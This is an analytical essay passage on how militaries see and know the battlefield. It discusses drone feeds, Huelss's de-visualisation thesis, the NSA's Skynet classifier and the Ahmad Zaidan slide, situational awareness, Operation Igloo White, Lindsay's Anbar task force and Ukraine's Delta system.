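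### Ambiguous pictures and hard facts

Saugmann, who studies images and security, sees a lasting conflict in all military imaging. Pictures are ambiguous and people have to interpret them, but commanders want "actionable intelligence", information definite enough to act on. Armed forces deal with the conflict by hiding the ambiguity, often with a caption. In videos that the Israel Defense Forces publish, for example, a label marks an otherwise unidentifiable building as a rocket factory seconds before a missile destroys it.

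An older example is Aerochrome, a Kodak film for aerial reconnaissance. Living leaves reflect a lot of infrared light, which the film shows as pink or red. Green paint that imitates leaves often reflects less, so painted camouflage can come out purple or blue. An interpreter still had to decide what each colour meant, even though the film seemed to settle whether a green patch was leaves or paint. When the artist Richard Mosse photographed the war in eastern Congo with Aerochrome, soldiers came out in the pink or red of living plants, and civilian houses in the purple or blue that was supposed to reveal camouflage.

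In machine learning, the counterpart of the caption is "ground truth", the label that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. For COCO, a large collection of labelled pictures from Microsoft, even experts often disagreed about whether an object was present, and the majority's answer became the ground truth. If three of five people say "lorry" and two say "bus", the dataset records only "lorry", and the disagreement is lost. Developers could instead record the split vote and train a model to be less certain about such pictures.

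Saugmann's main case is a video from an American Apache helicopter, published by WikiLeaks in 2010 as "Collateral Murder". In Baghdad in July 2007, the crew mistook two Reuters journalists' cameras for weapons and killed both men and about a dozen other people. Suchman and colleagues report that a soldier who reached the scene afterwards said others in the area did appear to have a rifle and a grenade launcher. When the video came out, the defence secretary, Robert Gates, said viewers were seeing the war "through a soda straw", without context, and spoke of the fog of war. But the pilots had told army investigators that visibility was good until their own shooting raised dust. On Saugmann's reading, officials treated the picture as clear enough to act on during the attack, but too unclear to judge the killings afterwards. WikiLeaks, for its part, added captions and cuts to tell viewers what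 to conclude.

The geographer Derek Gregory, in *Seeing like a military* (Geographical Imaginations, 2014), discusses the same attack as an example of "political technologies of vision", which armies combine with publicity and legal argument. The description fits the Baghdad video well, since officials, lawyers and campaigners argued for years about what it showed.

Saugmann is only partly right to treat ambiguity as something no technology can remove. Better sensors can help a great deal with mistakes like the one in Baghdad, where a closer or longer look might have shown that the object on the journalist's shoulder was a camera. They can help much less with mistakes like the one at Kunduz, where a sharper picture might have shown who was armed, but not whether a man collecting petrol supported the Taliban.

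### The drone feed and the soda straw

Drone crews complain that watching their video feed is like looking through a soda straw. Queisner (2017), in *Looking Through a Soda Straw*, takes the phrase from Timothy Cullen, a former US Air Force pilot who studied Reaper drone crews for his doctoral thesis. The feed lets a crew watch a house on another continent for hours, even in the dark, but it shows almost nothing around the house.

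The view narrows partly because a camera with a fixed number of pixels can show finer detail only by covering less ground. If a picture is 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, the picture shows a square 100 metres across. If the operator zooms in until each pixel covers 5 centimetres, the square is 50 metres across, a quarter of the area. In Ridley Scott's film *Body of Lies* (2008), which Queisner discusses, kidnappers exploit this limit by raising a cloud of dust and driving off in several directions, so that the drone can follow only one of their vehicles.

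An advanced cockpit for Predator and Reaper crews, which had not yet been used in combat when Queisner described it, shows a wide and a narrow view together. Its upper screens display a computer-generated landscape 120 degrees wide, with live video in a small frame in the middle. The wide view helps the crew find their way, but because it is mostly a model, it will not show a person who has just walked out of the live frame.

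The drone feed is an operational image in the instrumental sense. The crew steer and aim by it, and Queisner calls such images a precondition for action. This classification does not explain why the feed can mislead them, because a crew can aim by a bad picture just as they can by a good one. The legal scholar Nasser Hussain writes in Boston Review that the close-up also affects what people ask about a strike. Those who watch through the drone's camera argue about whether it hit the right person and how many bystanders died, but are less likely to ask why a military machine able to strike there exists at all. The idea of a scopic regime is more useful here than Farocki's operational image, because it concerns the questions that a kind of picture leads people to ask.

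### Footage from Ukraine

Zuchuat proposes a test for sorting the hundreds of thousands of combat videos that Ukrainian and Russian units have recorded since 2022. An image is "operational" if the operation could not proceed without it, and an "image of operation" if it merely records the operation. Surveillance drone video shown on a command-post screen is operational, as is the view through the goggles of a pilot steering an explosive drone into a tank. Footage from a soldier's helmet camera is an image of operation, because the assault would go ahead without it. It would presumably be operational if it were sent live to a commander who used it to give orders.

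Films often combine the two kinds of footage. In October 2023 the film-maker Oleg Sentsov, then commanding a Ukrainian assault unit, fought for nearly five hours in a trench near Avdiivka. He later posted about half an hour of helmet footage without music. In December the Ukrainian army's channel released a new version with drone footage, interviews and electronic music. When a soldier throws a grenade, the film cuts from his helmet camera to a drone's view of the explosion with sound recorded in the trench, a combination that no one at the battle saw and heard.

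Farocki distinguished operational images from images meant to entertain, instruct or sell, but the published films do all three, and some brigades attach links for volunteers. The drone footage remains operational after publication by Zuchuat's test, which depends on the footage's role in the attack. The helmet footage also becomes operational under Pantenburg's broadest definition if it persuades someone to enlist. It seems clearer to apply the term to a use of an image than to the file, so that the live drone feed was operational while it guided the attack and the recording is publicity when it helps a brigade recruit.

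The distinction matters to anyone who uses such films to judge how well commanders understood a battle. The Ukrainians lost the position, and a unit in a neighbouring trench was wiped out, but there are no pictures of what happened to that unit. The army's version still gives an impression of mastery, partly because the drone shots show the whole field from above.

### Does the device decide what people see?

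The main objection to this tradition is that it can imply that technology determines what people see. Saugmann finds this tendency in Virilio and in the German media theorist Friedrich Kittler, who treats the link between war and visual media as almost inevitable. The argument is roughly that speed wins wars and nothing carries information faster than light, so armies must adopt optical media, and soldiers come to see the world as those media present it. The last step needs the most support, since a soldier can receive a picture and still doubt it.

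UMBAU recounts that in 1593, almost two centuries before the first balloon flights, the Dutch artist Jacob de Gheyn drew the siege of Geertruidenberg as if from the air, combining a map with an imagined view of the troops. Commanders evidently wanted to look down on a battle long before any machine let them, so aircraft cannot have created that wish.

Studies of people at work provide more direct evidence. Instructors told the Reaper operators in Cullen's study to "become the camera", and after a couple of hundred hours the operators tilted their heads in front of the screen to look around an object. Queisner concludes that technology alone cannot explain this, because the operators had to learn it. At a US special operations base in Iraq in 2007–8, staff shaped their technology at least as much as it shaped them. Jon Lindsay, who served there, found that they spent much of their time struggling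 with messy data. The information system they built amplified their unit's preference for raids and did little to clarify the society around them, as Suchman and colleagues report.

Wilke replies most plainly that the view from above and the technology do not determine how people interpret what they see. The Kunduz case supports her, since two groups interpreted the same video feed differently, but it also supports a weaker version of Virilio's claim. The feed showed grainy black-and-white shapes, and neither group could tell which shapes were the kidnapped drivers. The camera limited what anyone could learn from the picture, but each group's interpretation depended on orders, fear and training.

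## The argument that AI removes human seeing from war

At Kunduz, two groups of people watched the same video and disagreed about what it meant. Huelss (2024), in *Transcending the fog of war?*, argues that the US military is moving towards a way of fighting in which people will often see no video, because software will interpret the sensor data and show them only the result. Huelss, who teaches international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, calls this process "de-visualisation" and expects people to lose much of their control over the use of force because of it.

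### Three kinds of lost sight

Huelss uses the word in three senses. The plainest is that people do less looking, whether with their own eyes or through a camera. Project Maven was meant to do this from the start. Jack Shanahan, a general who led it, said the software would spare people from staring at a video screen for 11 hours at a time.

De-visualisation also covers what algorithms leave out. A program that picks out vehicles in drone footage also determines which parts nobody will look at. Finally, Huelss includes deliberate attempts to disrupt machine sight, such as printed patterns that make a classifier mislabel an object. He argues that ordinary camouflage interferes with sensing, while these patterns interfere with the step the JADC2 plan calls "make sense".

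Evidence for one of these does not necessarily support the others. An enemy can deceive a detector while an analyst is watching the same footage, in which case human sight is the remedy. An analyst who watches every minute without software will still overlook things.

The article's other main term, "post-scopic regime", concerns proof. A scopic regime includes rules about what counts as visual evidence, and Huelss thinks AI is changing those rules. Officers who relied on drones could justify a strike by pointing to what the camera showed. In a post-scopic regime, they would cite the superiority of the technology that recommended the strike. Huelss accepts that they would still look at screens, but the evidence would no longer be something anyone had seen.

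Huelss connects this change with an "algorithmic fog of war", a phrase he takes from a 2019 article by the journalist Will Knight. Clausewitz's fog was uncertainty about the battlefield, and commanders knew they were in it. The algorithmic fog comes from the software, because its users cannot tell what it has left out or whether an enemy has deceived it. Huelss worries most about people who see a clean, orderly map, because nothing on it gives them a reason to doubt it.

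### From sight to control

The argument runs through the whole article and has roughly these steps:

1. People control the use of force only if they know enough about the situation to judge it for themselves.
2. In war, this knowledge has rested mainly on human sight.
3. AI replaces sight with the output of statistical pattern recognition, which a person cannot check by looking.
4. The speed of AI-enabled operations leaves no time to check the output in other ways.
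5. People therefore keep the formal power to approve or stop an action, but lose the knowledge they need to use it well.

Huelss describes what remains as "only an abstract option to control actions". An officer could still refuse a strike, but would have no independent grounds for deciding which strikes to refuse. The argument depends on the claim about speed, because an officer who had time but could not see a target could send a drone or call a nearby unit to check it.

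Control requires knowledge, but not necessarily knowledge of each target. A commander who has learned from tests that one in five symbols of a certain kind is false can require a second source for every symbol of that kind. This is a form of control that depends more on statistics about the system than on sight.

### Skynet and the journalist

Huelss builds his article around the JADC2 plan and adds shorter examples from projects and products. One is Skynet, a programme of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. Skynet searched Pakistani mobile phone records for al-Qaeda's couriers, who carried messages by hand. Edward Snowden leaked presentations about it, and The Intercept published them in 2015. The main one, NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), describes an experiment in some detail.

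The engineers began with seven phones that they attributed to known couriers. From phone company records, they calculated 80 features for each phone, such as how many masts it had connected to and how many calls it received each day. These records are metadata, which cover when and where people used their phones and whom they called, but not what anyone said. The engineers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, to tell the couriers' phones from 100,000 others chosen at random. They used it to score about 55 million phones that had been active in Pakistan and had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan.

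The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The engineers made a slide with a map of the phone's journeys, Zaidan's photograph and his number on a terrorism watch list. They described him on it as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015) that he belonged to either group. Letters from bin Laden's compound indicate that al-Qaeda dealt with Zaidan as a journalist. In one, bin Laden asked his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary.

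The map was drawn from phone records, although it looks like a view of a man's journeys from above. When a phone contacts a mast by radio, which is invisible, the phone company's computer stores the mast's number and the time. The NSA's software plotted the masts and joined them with coloured lines. Each line is an inference that the phone moved from one mast to the next, and a reader must also infer that the same person carried it throughout. Huelss calls this a "visualisation of the non-visual" and argues that the neat lines made an interpretation look like an observation.

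The slide supports him in one small detail. The engineers wrote "PROB", apparently for "probably", before Zaidan's name because they were not certain who used the phone. They did not qualify the statement that he belonged to al-Qaeda.

The classifier did not produce that statement, however. The presentation contains no evidence for the accusation, and Zaidan already had a watch-list number, from which The Intercept inferred that the government had an earlier file on him. The slide therefore showed a new score beside an older suspicion, and readers could take each as confirming the other. The score measured only how closely someone's phone use resembled the couriers'. A reporter who regularly travels to meet militants may well use a phone in a similar way, so the score could be accurate even if the accusation was false.

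Huelss also describes projects like Skynet as attempts to use deep neural networks that find patterns without labelled examples. The classifier in this experiment was simpler and learned from labelled examples. People had defined suspicious behaviour by choosing the seven phones, so the result was less of a machine's independent judgement than Huelss suggests.

The engineers estimated that they could find half the couriers while wrongly flagging 0.18 per cent of other phones. They cut this rate to 0.008 per cent by adding training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". The lower rate still means about 4,400 false alarms among 55 million phones. If there were 100 (an invented figure) real couriers, the classifier would find 50, and about one flagged phone in 90 would belong to a courier.

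Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports a harsher criticism from the data scientist Patrick Ball, who said the assessment was worthless if the NSA had tested the classifier on its training records. For the seven phones, the engineers had guarded against this by training on six at a time and checking whether the classifier found the seventh. But the test was so small that a single phone changed the miss rate by 14 percentage points.

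Ball's objection may apply better to another result. Of the 500 phones with the highest scores, the NSA was already monitoring 21, while a random selection would have contained fewer than one on average. The engineers took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". But the count was only 5 before they added phones from the intelligence reports to the training data, and they did not mention excluding those phones from the new count. The NSA may also have been wrong to suspect the people it was monitoring.

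The engineers called their results preliminary, wrote that much remained to be done, and defended the classifier by comparing its output with lists people had made. This counts against the idea of a post-scopic regime, in which faith in the technology replaces evidence. In a second presentation, available as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), the NSA put a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and set priorities. Analysts could look for shared contacts, for example, or for two phones that repeatedly travelled together.

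It remains unclear what happened to the people Skynet flagged. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but no public evidence connects a Skynet score with a particular strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says such analysis was more likely one of several sources that analysts and commanders used. Zaidan sued the US government, alleging that he was on a kill list because of Skynet, and in 2018 a federal court found the claim too speculative, according to Midpage's *Zaidan v. Trump*. He became media adviser to Syria's transitional president in August 2025, Jordan Daily reported.

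Skynet is good evidence that a map can make a statistical result look like something a person saw. It is weak evidence that AI reduces what people see, since an analyst reading the same phone records on paper would not have seen Zaidan either. It also has little bearing on speed, because nothing in the presentations suggests that analysts had to act within minutes, and Huelss acknowledges that no action followed directly from the software's output.

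### Did commanders ever see the battlefield?

The premise that military knowledge has rested on human sight is doubtful for commanders. Staff officers moved pins on a map to mark things they had heard about by radio, and radar operators in the Second World War tracked aircraft they could not see. Huelss describes how military sensing moved beyond the eye after that war, yet he also writes that ways of seeing and knowing "have remained stable for centuries".

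A narrower premise survives the objection. Even if commanders always saw the battlefield second-hand, they lose witnesses if software replaces the people who reported to them. When a patrol reported a tank, somebody had looked at it, and headquarters could ask how far away it was and whether the patrol was sure. A radar operator could explain that an echo was faint. A classifier runs far from the tank and returns only a label and perhaps a score.

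Witnesses can mislead too, as the Afghan informant at Kunduz apparently did. According to Just Security, there is no particular reason for the law of war to treat analysis like Skynet's as inherently different from an informant's report, since either may be wrong. The legal questions are how much weight people give a source and what they do when in doubt. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires them to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, although the Pentagon's law of war manual at the time rejected that presumption.

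Just Security raises the concern that governments spend far more on tools for identifying targets than on tools for confirming that people are civilians. This fits Huelss's idea of selective non-seeing better than his claim about the decline of human sight, because a force that assigns analysts to look for fighters but none to look for civilians will overlook civilians whether or not it uses AI.

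### What people can still check

Whether a person can check a machine's output by looking depends on the sensor. Maven's users can open the satellite image behind a symbol, and Huelss accepts that human sight still has a role when people act on data that software has screened. Users who open these images can find false symbols, but not objects that the software missed. Phone metadata has no image behind it, so checking it requires other evidence, such as a witness or a recorded call. The third step of the argument is therefore too strong for symbols that users can check against an image, but about right for missed objects and for signals that were never visible.

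Huelss spends much of the article on how easily people can deceive image classifiers. This is in tension with his prediction, because the less reliable a classifier is, the more reason there is to keep someone looking at the pictures. In Somalia, for example, special operations troops disconnected Maven's early algorithms when they proved useless.

Huelss replies in effect that belief in AI is strong enough to override such concerns. He writes that findings about these weaknesses have "virtually no platform in governmental-military discourse". But he also cites the Pentagon's own four-year research programme on defending AI against deception, and a former deputy defence secretary's warning about poisoned training data. The Pentagon evidently knew of the problem, though this knowledge may not have changed what it bought.

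Marijn Hoijtink's essay on experimentation in war, in the collection *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), supports him better. She argues that Western armed forces have adopted Silicon Valley's habit of treating failure as a necessary step towards the next version. This can speed up the use of risky systems in war and protect the approach from criticism. On this view, people may stop checking a detector even if it performs poorly. Somalia fits both accounts, since the troops disconnected the algorithms but the project continued.

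### Speed as a choice

Huelss quotes a US national commission on AI to show that people are too slow. The commission wrote in 2021 that no human operator could defend against machines making thousands of manoeuvres per second. That is a good argument for automating parts of missile defence, but it does not apply to an attack on a building, because that decision can probably wait a day.

Between these extremes, tempo is partly a policy choice. The Army's leaders set the goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, for example, and they could set a slower pace for targets that are unlikely to move. They have less freedom when an enemy missile launcher may drive away during a second check, but they can still decide which risks justify the hurry. In *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, Baker (2026) similarly blames choices that people made over many years, not a chatbot, for an American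 strike on a school.

AI could even leave more time for judgement. Pfaff argues in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph from August 2026, that commanders and their staffs now spend less time assembling information and more time interpreting it and judging uncertainty. Shanahan likewise said that Maven "gives humans time back".

Whether officers use the saved time for checking depends on the headquarters. In its exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used much of the saving to work with a smaller staff. That may be an excellent use of the technology, but it does not give each remaining officer more time to look at a target.

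### Plans, demonstrations and practice

Most of Huelss's evidence consists of strategy papers, official briefings, budget figures and companies' descriptions of their products. He discusses an April 2023 Palantir demonstration in which an operator questions a language model and chooses among the actions it recommends, and he quotes the defence company Anduril's claim that its Lattice software coordinates machines at "speeds beyond human capacity". These sources are good evidence of what officials want and what companies hope to sell, but they cannot establish how often an officer in a working headquarters opens an image or rejects a recommendation.

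Huelss argues that the military and its suppliers exaggerate what AI can do, but his forecast that people will lose control relies heavily on their descriptions of the future. He writes that JADC2 will use AI to put people "on the loop" or even "out of the loop" in certain parts of the process. His only source for this is a 2016 book chapter by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which predates the plan. In the passages he quotes from the JADC2 strategy, the military promises to speed up "the commander's decision cycle", which still includes a commander.

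In *Military demonstrations as digital spectacles*, Vanderborght and Nadibaidze (2025) use similar material for a different purpose, to examine how virtual presentations of decision-support systems shape perceptions of war. Demonstrations provide direct evidence about persuasion, but only indirect evidence about what happens in a headquarters.

### Later uses and a possible test

No published reply yet seems to test de-visualisation against observed practice. Later work more often makes related arguments. Csernatoni and colleagues share Huelss's doubts about meaningful human control but stress that agency is distributed between people and machines and that judgement and emotion still matter in war, whereas Huelss expects a "unified technological agency" to take over perceiving and deciding. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology, about a short story on military AI, is closer to Huelss's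 idea of algorithmic fog. It describes the fog of war in 2026 as confusion about the logic of one's own decision systems, with commanders under pressure to trust recommendations that nobody has explained.

An exercise could test the thesis by recording what people looked at separately from how well they judged. Suppose two targeting cells, one using an AI-enabled display and the other using older methods, receive the same sensor data containing 20 planted decoys. If the AI-enabled cell rarely opens an image and approves strikes on 15 decoys, while the other approves strikes on 5, Huelss's argument gains strong support. If the AI-enabled cell rarely opens an image but approves strikes on only 3 decoys, because it routinely asks for a second source, then people have stopped looking without losing control.

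The organisers could then repeat the exercise with twice as much time. If the first cell approved 5 decoys instead of 15, haste would have caused most of its earlier mistakes, and a commander could prevent them by ordering a slower pace. The organisers would also have to count the real launchers and civilian vehicles that each cell missed, since a cell could avoid every decoy and still overlook a family's car beside a real target.

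## Situational awareness and the promise of complete knowledge

Psychologists use the term situational awareness for what people, such as the members of a targeting cell, know when they make decisions. Counting decoys and overlooked cars would show how well the cell chose, but not what its members knew. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, published the most influential definition in 1995. It divides awareness into perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next.

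*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) explains the model to people who test military equipment, using the example of an air traffic controller. Suppose two aircraft are 40 nautical miles apart, each flying at 480 knots. The controller perceives the aircraft by seeing both on the screen, and comprehends the situation by noticing that they are at the same height and heading straight for each other. Projection means working out that the gap is closing by 16 nautical miles a minute, so the aircraft will meet in two and a half minutes.

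A sharper radar picture improves perception, but it does not help a controller who fails to notice that two aircraft are at the same altitude. Projection is harder in war than in air traffic control because airline pilots announce their routes and want to avoid a collision, whereas enemy commanders hide their plans and may change them when they learn that someone is watching.

Endsley also devised the best-known way to measure awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Experimenters stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the participants what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Gonzalez and colleagues, who used the technique to score computer models of human operators, cite studies that validated it in several fields. An easier method is to ask participants to rate their own awareness, but people cannot report what they failed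 to notice, and a good or bad result in the exercise can influence their ratings.

Suppose a headquarters tests a new display by asking its staff 20 questions each on perception, comprehension and projection. With the old map they get 12, 10 and 8 right. With the new display they get 18, 10 and 8. They can place far more of the enemy's vehicles but have no better idea of what the enemy is doing. If the organisers had only asked whether the display helped, most of the staff would probably have said yes. Comprehension could even fall, since *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites research in which extra information improved decisions up to a point and then made them worse.

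The technique requires a known set of correct answers. The organisers of a simulation know where every vehicle is and what the enemy intends, but nobody in a war does, so a headquarters in the field cannot score itself this way.

### The closed world

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objects to the way armed forces use the idea of situational awareness. In *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022), she builds on the historian Paul Edwards's term "closed world", which he used for the Cold War ambition to watch the whole globe as a single system and control events in it with computers.

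She argues that military writing on situational awareness treats the situation as separate from the force observing it. On that assumption, uncertainty comes from missing data or slow processing. The remedy is more sensors and then, when these produce more data than people can read, software to sort it. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary who helped lead the national commission on AI, expressed this assumption in 2021 when he said the aim was to make sure "that the commander's perceived reality equals actual reality", and that AI would be right more often than people facing a flood of data.

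Suchman objects that a force partly creates the categories it uses, such as "militant", so it will repeat the mistakes in those categories however much data it sorts into them. She also objects that the force changes the situation it observes. For example, a raid on the wrong house can turn a family against the soldiers. Commanders who ignore both problems will take each failure as a sign that they need more data, and will buy more sensors and software.

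The standard models do allow for the effects of people's own actions. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* describes a loop in which each action changes the surroundings, which people then perceive again. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, call military environments "open systems" that no commander can control absolutely. A headquarters could therefore treat its own raid as a possible cause of an attack the following week without giving up Endsley's model, but someone would have to record the raid, the attack and the connection between them.

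### Accuracy and identification

Suchman's other main argument, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, is that hitting a chosen target and choosing the right one are different kinds of accuracy. She starts from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missiles, in which accuracy meant whether a missile fired from thousands of miles away would land on a known military installation. In counterterrorism, the weapon usually hits what its operators aim at, and the dispute is about who was there.

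Better identification can increase the share of shots that hit a correct target more than better weapon accuracy can. If a hypothetical weapon hits its aim point 95 per cent of the time and the identification is right 80 per cent of the time, 76 per cent of shots hit a correct target. A weapon that hits 99 per cent of the time raises this only to 79 per cent, and even a perfect one cannot raise it above 80 per cent. Keeping the original weapon but improving identification to 95 per cent raises it to 90 per cent.

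Project Maven's first training set contained 150,000 hand-labelled images in 38 categories. One label, according to Suchman's *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025), was "ISIS pickup truck". A detector can learn the shape of a pickup, and perhaps of a gun mounted on the back, but whether the truck belongs to the Islamic State depends on who is driving it. In 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief who chaired the Pentagon's innovation board, acknowledged that algorithms of the time needed millions of examples and that terrorism was, fortunately, rare.

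Suchman also cites figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism on 3,341 people killed by US drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The Bureau classed 52 of them as high-profile targets, 534 as civilians, 190 as children and the remaining 2,565, or 77 per cent, as "other". These figures undermine official claims of precision, because nobody can say how often the strikes killed the right people without knowing who most of the dead were. They do not give an error rate, since the people classed as "other" may have been fighters.

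Work replies that people already make these mistakes. He cited a study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan, which found that human misidentification caused half of the cases where forces hit a non-combatant or a protected site. He argued that if AI could improve identification, it would be wrong not to try. Suchman calls this a leap of faith, because software trained on a force's categories will reproduce them. Each may be right about a different kind of mistake. Software might have recognised the journalists' cameras in Baghdad, but it would not have corrected the assumption at Kunduz that everyone near the lorries was involved.

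To find out which mistakes it corrects, militaries would have to check strikes afterwards, and the American record on this is poor. The journalist Azmat Khan analysed more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths in air strikes between 2014 and 2018, and spent five years visiting the sites. She found many more deaths than the military had counted, and found that it had repeatedly failed to visit the sites or work out what had gone wrong. Suchman regards this kind of ignorance as part of how the system works, since it lets officials go on describing their wars as precise. Khan's work is strong evidence that the military neglected to find out, but weaker evidence that such knowledge is out of reach, because she collected it with far fewer resources.

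### Operation Igloo White

The United States tried to monitor a battlefield with sensors and computers half a century before Maven. The Ho Chi Minh Trail was a network of jungle roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. From 1967 to 1972, as Edwards recounts in *The Closed World* (1996), Operation Igloo White scattered thousands of sensors along it, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. The sensors detected engine noise, movement, body heat and the smell of urine. Their signals went to a surveillance centre in Thailand, where a computer display showed something moving along the trail as a white line moving across a map. The computers estimated its course and speed, and jets bombed the map square it had reached. The process normally took no more than five minutes, and in most cases no American saw the target.

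The sensors recorded sounds, vibrations and smells, but not what had produced them. To fool them, the North Vietnamese played tape recordings of lorries and hung up bags of urine, and the jets bombed empty jungle. The Air Force still claimed to have destroyed more lorries in one year than the US embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam, though daytime reconnaissance flights found few wrecks.

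The operators had no good way to tell from the display that they were mistaken. When a white line disappeared after a strike, the bombs might have hit a lorry or destroyed the sensor, or the driver might have switched off the engine. Suchman quotes Edwards on the wide gap between official claims of success and the pessimism of soldiers on the ground. In 1969, while the operation was still running, the Army's chief of staff, William Westmoreland, predicted an "automated battlefield" within ten years.

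The same technology worked better in early 1968 at Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, where sensors helped artillery crews fire on troops approaching in the dark. Almost anyone moving towards the base at night was an attacker, so detecting movement was nearly enough. On the trail, the Americans also needed to know what had moved and whether the bombs had hit it. Today's cameras would have exposed a tape recorder at once, although a good dummy lorry might still go undetected. Better sensors alone would not have ensured that anyone went to count the wrecks.

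### A task force in Anbar

Igloo White had a single control centre, whereas the special operations task force that Jon Lindsay studied in western Iraq had hundreds of laptops. *Target Practice* (Lindsay, 2017) describes his six-month deployment there as a naval reservist in 2007–8. He worked at the headquarters of the task force, which had about 400 people, and observed more than 200 raids that captured more than 300 people. His method was autoethnography, in which researchers study a group they belong to and use their own experience as evidence. His colleagues knew he was an academic. He could not make recordings because of secrecy, and military reviewers cleared the article without cuts.

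By then violence in Anbar province had fallen to its lowest level since the start of the war, and the 30,000 Marines there concentrated on security and reconstruction. The task force was built around Navy SEALs, commandos who trained for raids and gained status from them, and it could choose its own missions. Lindsay oversaw the alternatives to raiding, such as work with tribal leaders, and often failed to persuade anyone to prefer them.

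The information system strengthened the preference for raids at each step. SEALs who ran informants asked them mainly about suspects. When the informants talked about local politics, the SEALs recorded it in a separate system or not at all. Analysts filed drone video under the target's code name and did not index it by place, so nobody could later use it to study a neighbourhood. Units started with people they already suspected, and headquarters supplied the justification afterwards, although headquarters was supposed to decide first which parts of the insurgency mattered and analysts were then supposed to look for the people who ran them.

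Some of the resulting displays were misleading. Headquarters kept a "top ten" list of targets and divided it evenly among its three units to avoid appearing to favour one, so the list could not show where the insurgency was strongest. Network diagrams joined people with lines labelled "associated", which could make a delivery boy look like a conspirator. One analyst entered sheep in the "person" category to track a shepherd who used them to smuggle weapons, and a colleague who inherited the diagram might not have understood the entry.

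Lindsay calls the effort of working with such material "data friction", a term he takes from Edwards's later work on climate science. Friction usually slows an organisation down. In Anbar it also influenced what the task force did, because staff with limited time fixed only the parts of the system they needed for the next raid.

For the same reason, the task force could not tell whether its raids worked. Its mission-tracking spreadsheet had no column for the target's name and little about outcomes. Its server held more than a million files and gained 526 a day, half of them duplicates. To learn how often raids captured the intended person, or whether attacks fell afterwards, someone would have had to collect incompatible records from several offices, reformat them by hand and do it again the following month. The task force got much better feedback about the raids themselves than about their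 later effects. Everyone knew at once if a SEAL was wounded, but a prisoner's angry brother might join the insurgency months later without anyone connecting it to the raid. The top targets on the list at the start of the deployment were still on it at the end.

Lindsay suspects that the raids had little effect on al-Qaeda in Iraq, but he could not measure their effect, and he warns that his job biased him against raiding. A study of one unit also cannot separate the influence of its software from the influence of its culture. The Marines presumably used much the same office programs but pursued different goals, which suggests that the culture came first. The article is most convincing on the task force's failure to evaluate itself, because the column was missing regardless of what anyone thinks of raids.

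This unit's experience also complicates Suchman's picture of a military that dreams of seeing everything. The unit could not find its own files, and even its map of friendly troops was incomplete because beacons failed, groups split up and some missions were too secret to display. An area that looked empty on the map could therefore contain American soldiers.

### The military case and Ukraine's Delta

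Supporters of these systems can argue for them without promising complete knowledge, on the grounds that commanders have to decide with whatever they know, that waiting for certainty also causes deaths, and that a good shared picture is better than the alternatives. During the battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units lost track of one another and an American A-10 aircraft attacked a group of Marines. Madison and colleagues blame poor communication. A map that shows every headquarters the positions of friendly troops is a direct remedy for that kind of mistake, even if a few symbols are missing.

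Matei and Reed reject the idea that everyone should see everything. They want detailed data to flow up to headquarters and short, relevant messages to flow down. Instead of 40 reports of collapsed bridges, a battalion commander would get one message saying that the main supply route is blocked and naming another. They also warn that a detailed live picture can tempt generals to manage every platoon. Their strongest quantitative evidence is a simulation by systems-engineering students at the US Military Academy, in which AI decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing on it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes.

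Ukraine's Delta system, a live map that combines drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and soldiers' reports, offers evidence from an actual war. Ukraine had inherited a rigid Soviet command structure much like Russia's, which helped Russia predict its moves in 2014, according to *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* (Bondar, 2025). Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group of technologists, created an early version of Delta in 2015, according to CEPA's *The Heart of War*. In 2022 Delta gave Ukrainian troops a current picture of the Russian advance. Within days they were attacking the advance at its weaker points and forcing the Russians back, according to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*.

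Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, by an officer who observed parts of Delta while assigned to the American-led assistance group for Ukraine, compares the system with the usual US Army process. In the Army process, an intelligence section validates a report of a vehicle, a headquarters sets its priority, and another cell assigns a weapon. The vehicle may have left by the time the order comes back down. In Delta, one unit's drone can find the vehicle, an analyst elsewhere can identify it, and a third unit with a weapon in range can see the result on the same map.

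Delta also keeps a record behind each symbol. This can include the image or video, the time, earlier sightings and the name or call sign of whoever reported the object, so a user with doubts can look at the evidence and contact the source directly. The task force in Anbar lacked such a record. Its intelligence staff removed source details from sensitive reports to protect the sources, and its target slides circulated without showing where their claims came from.

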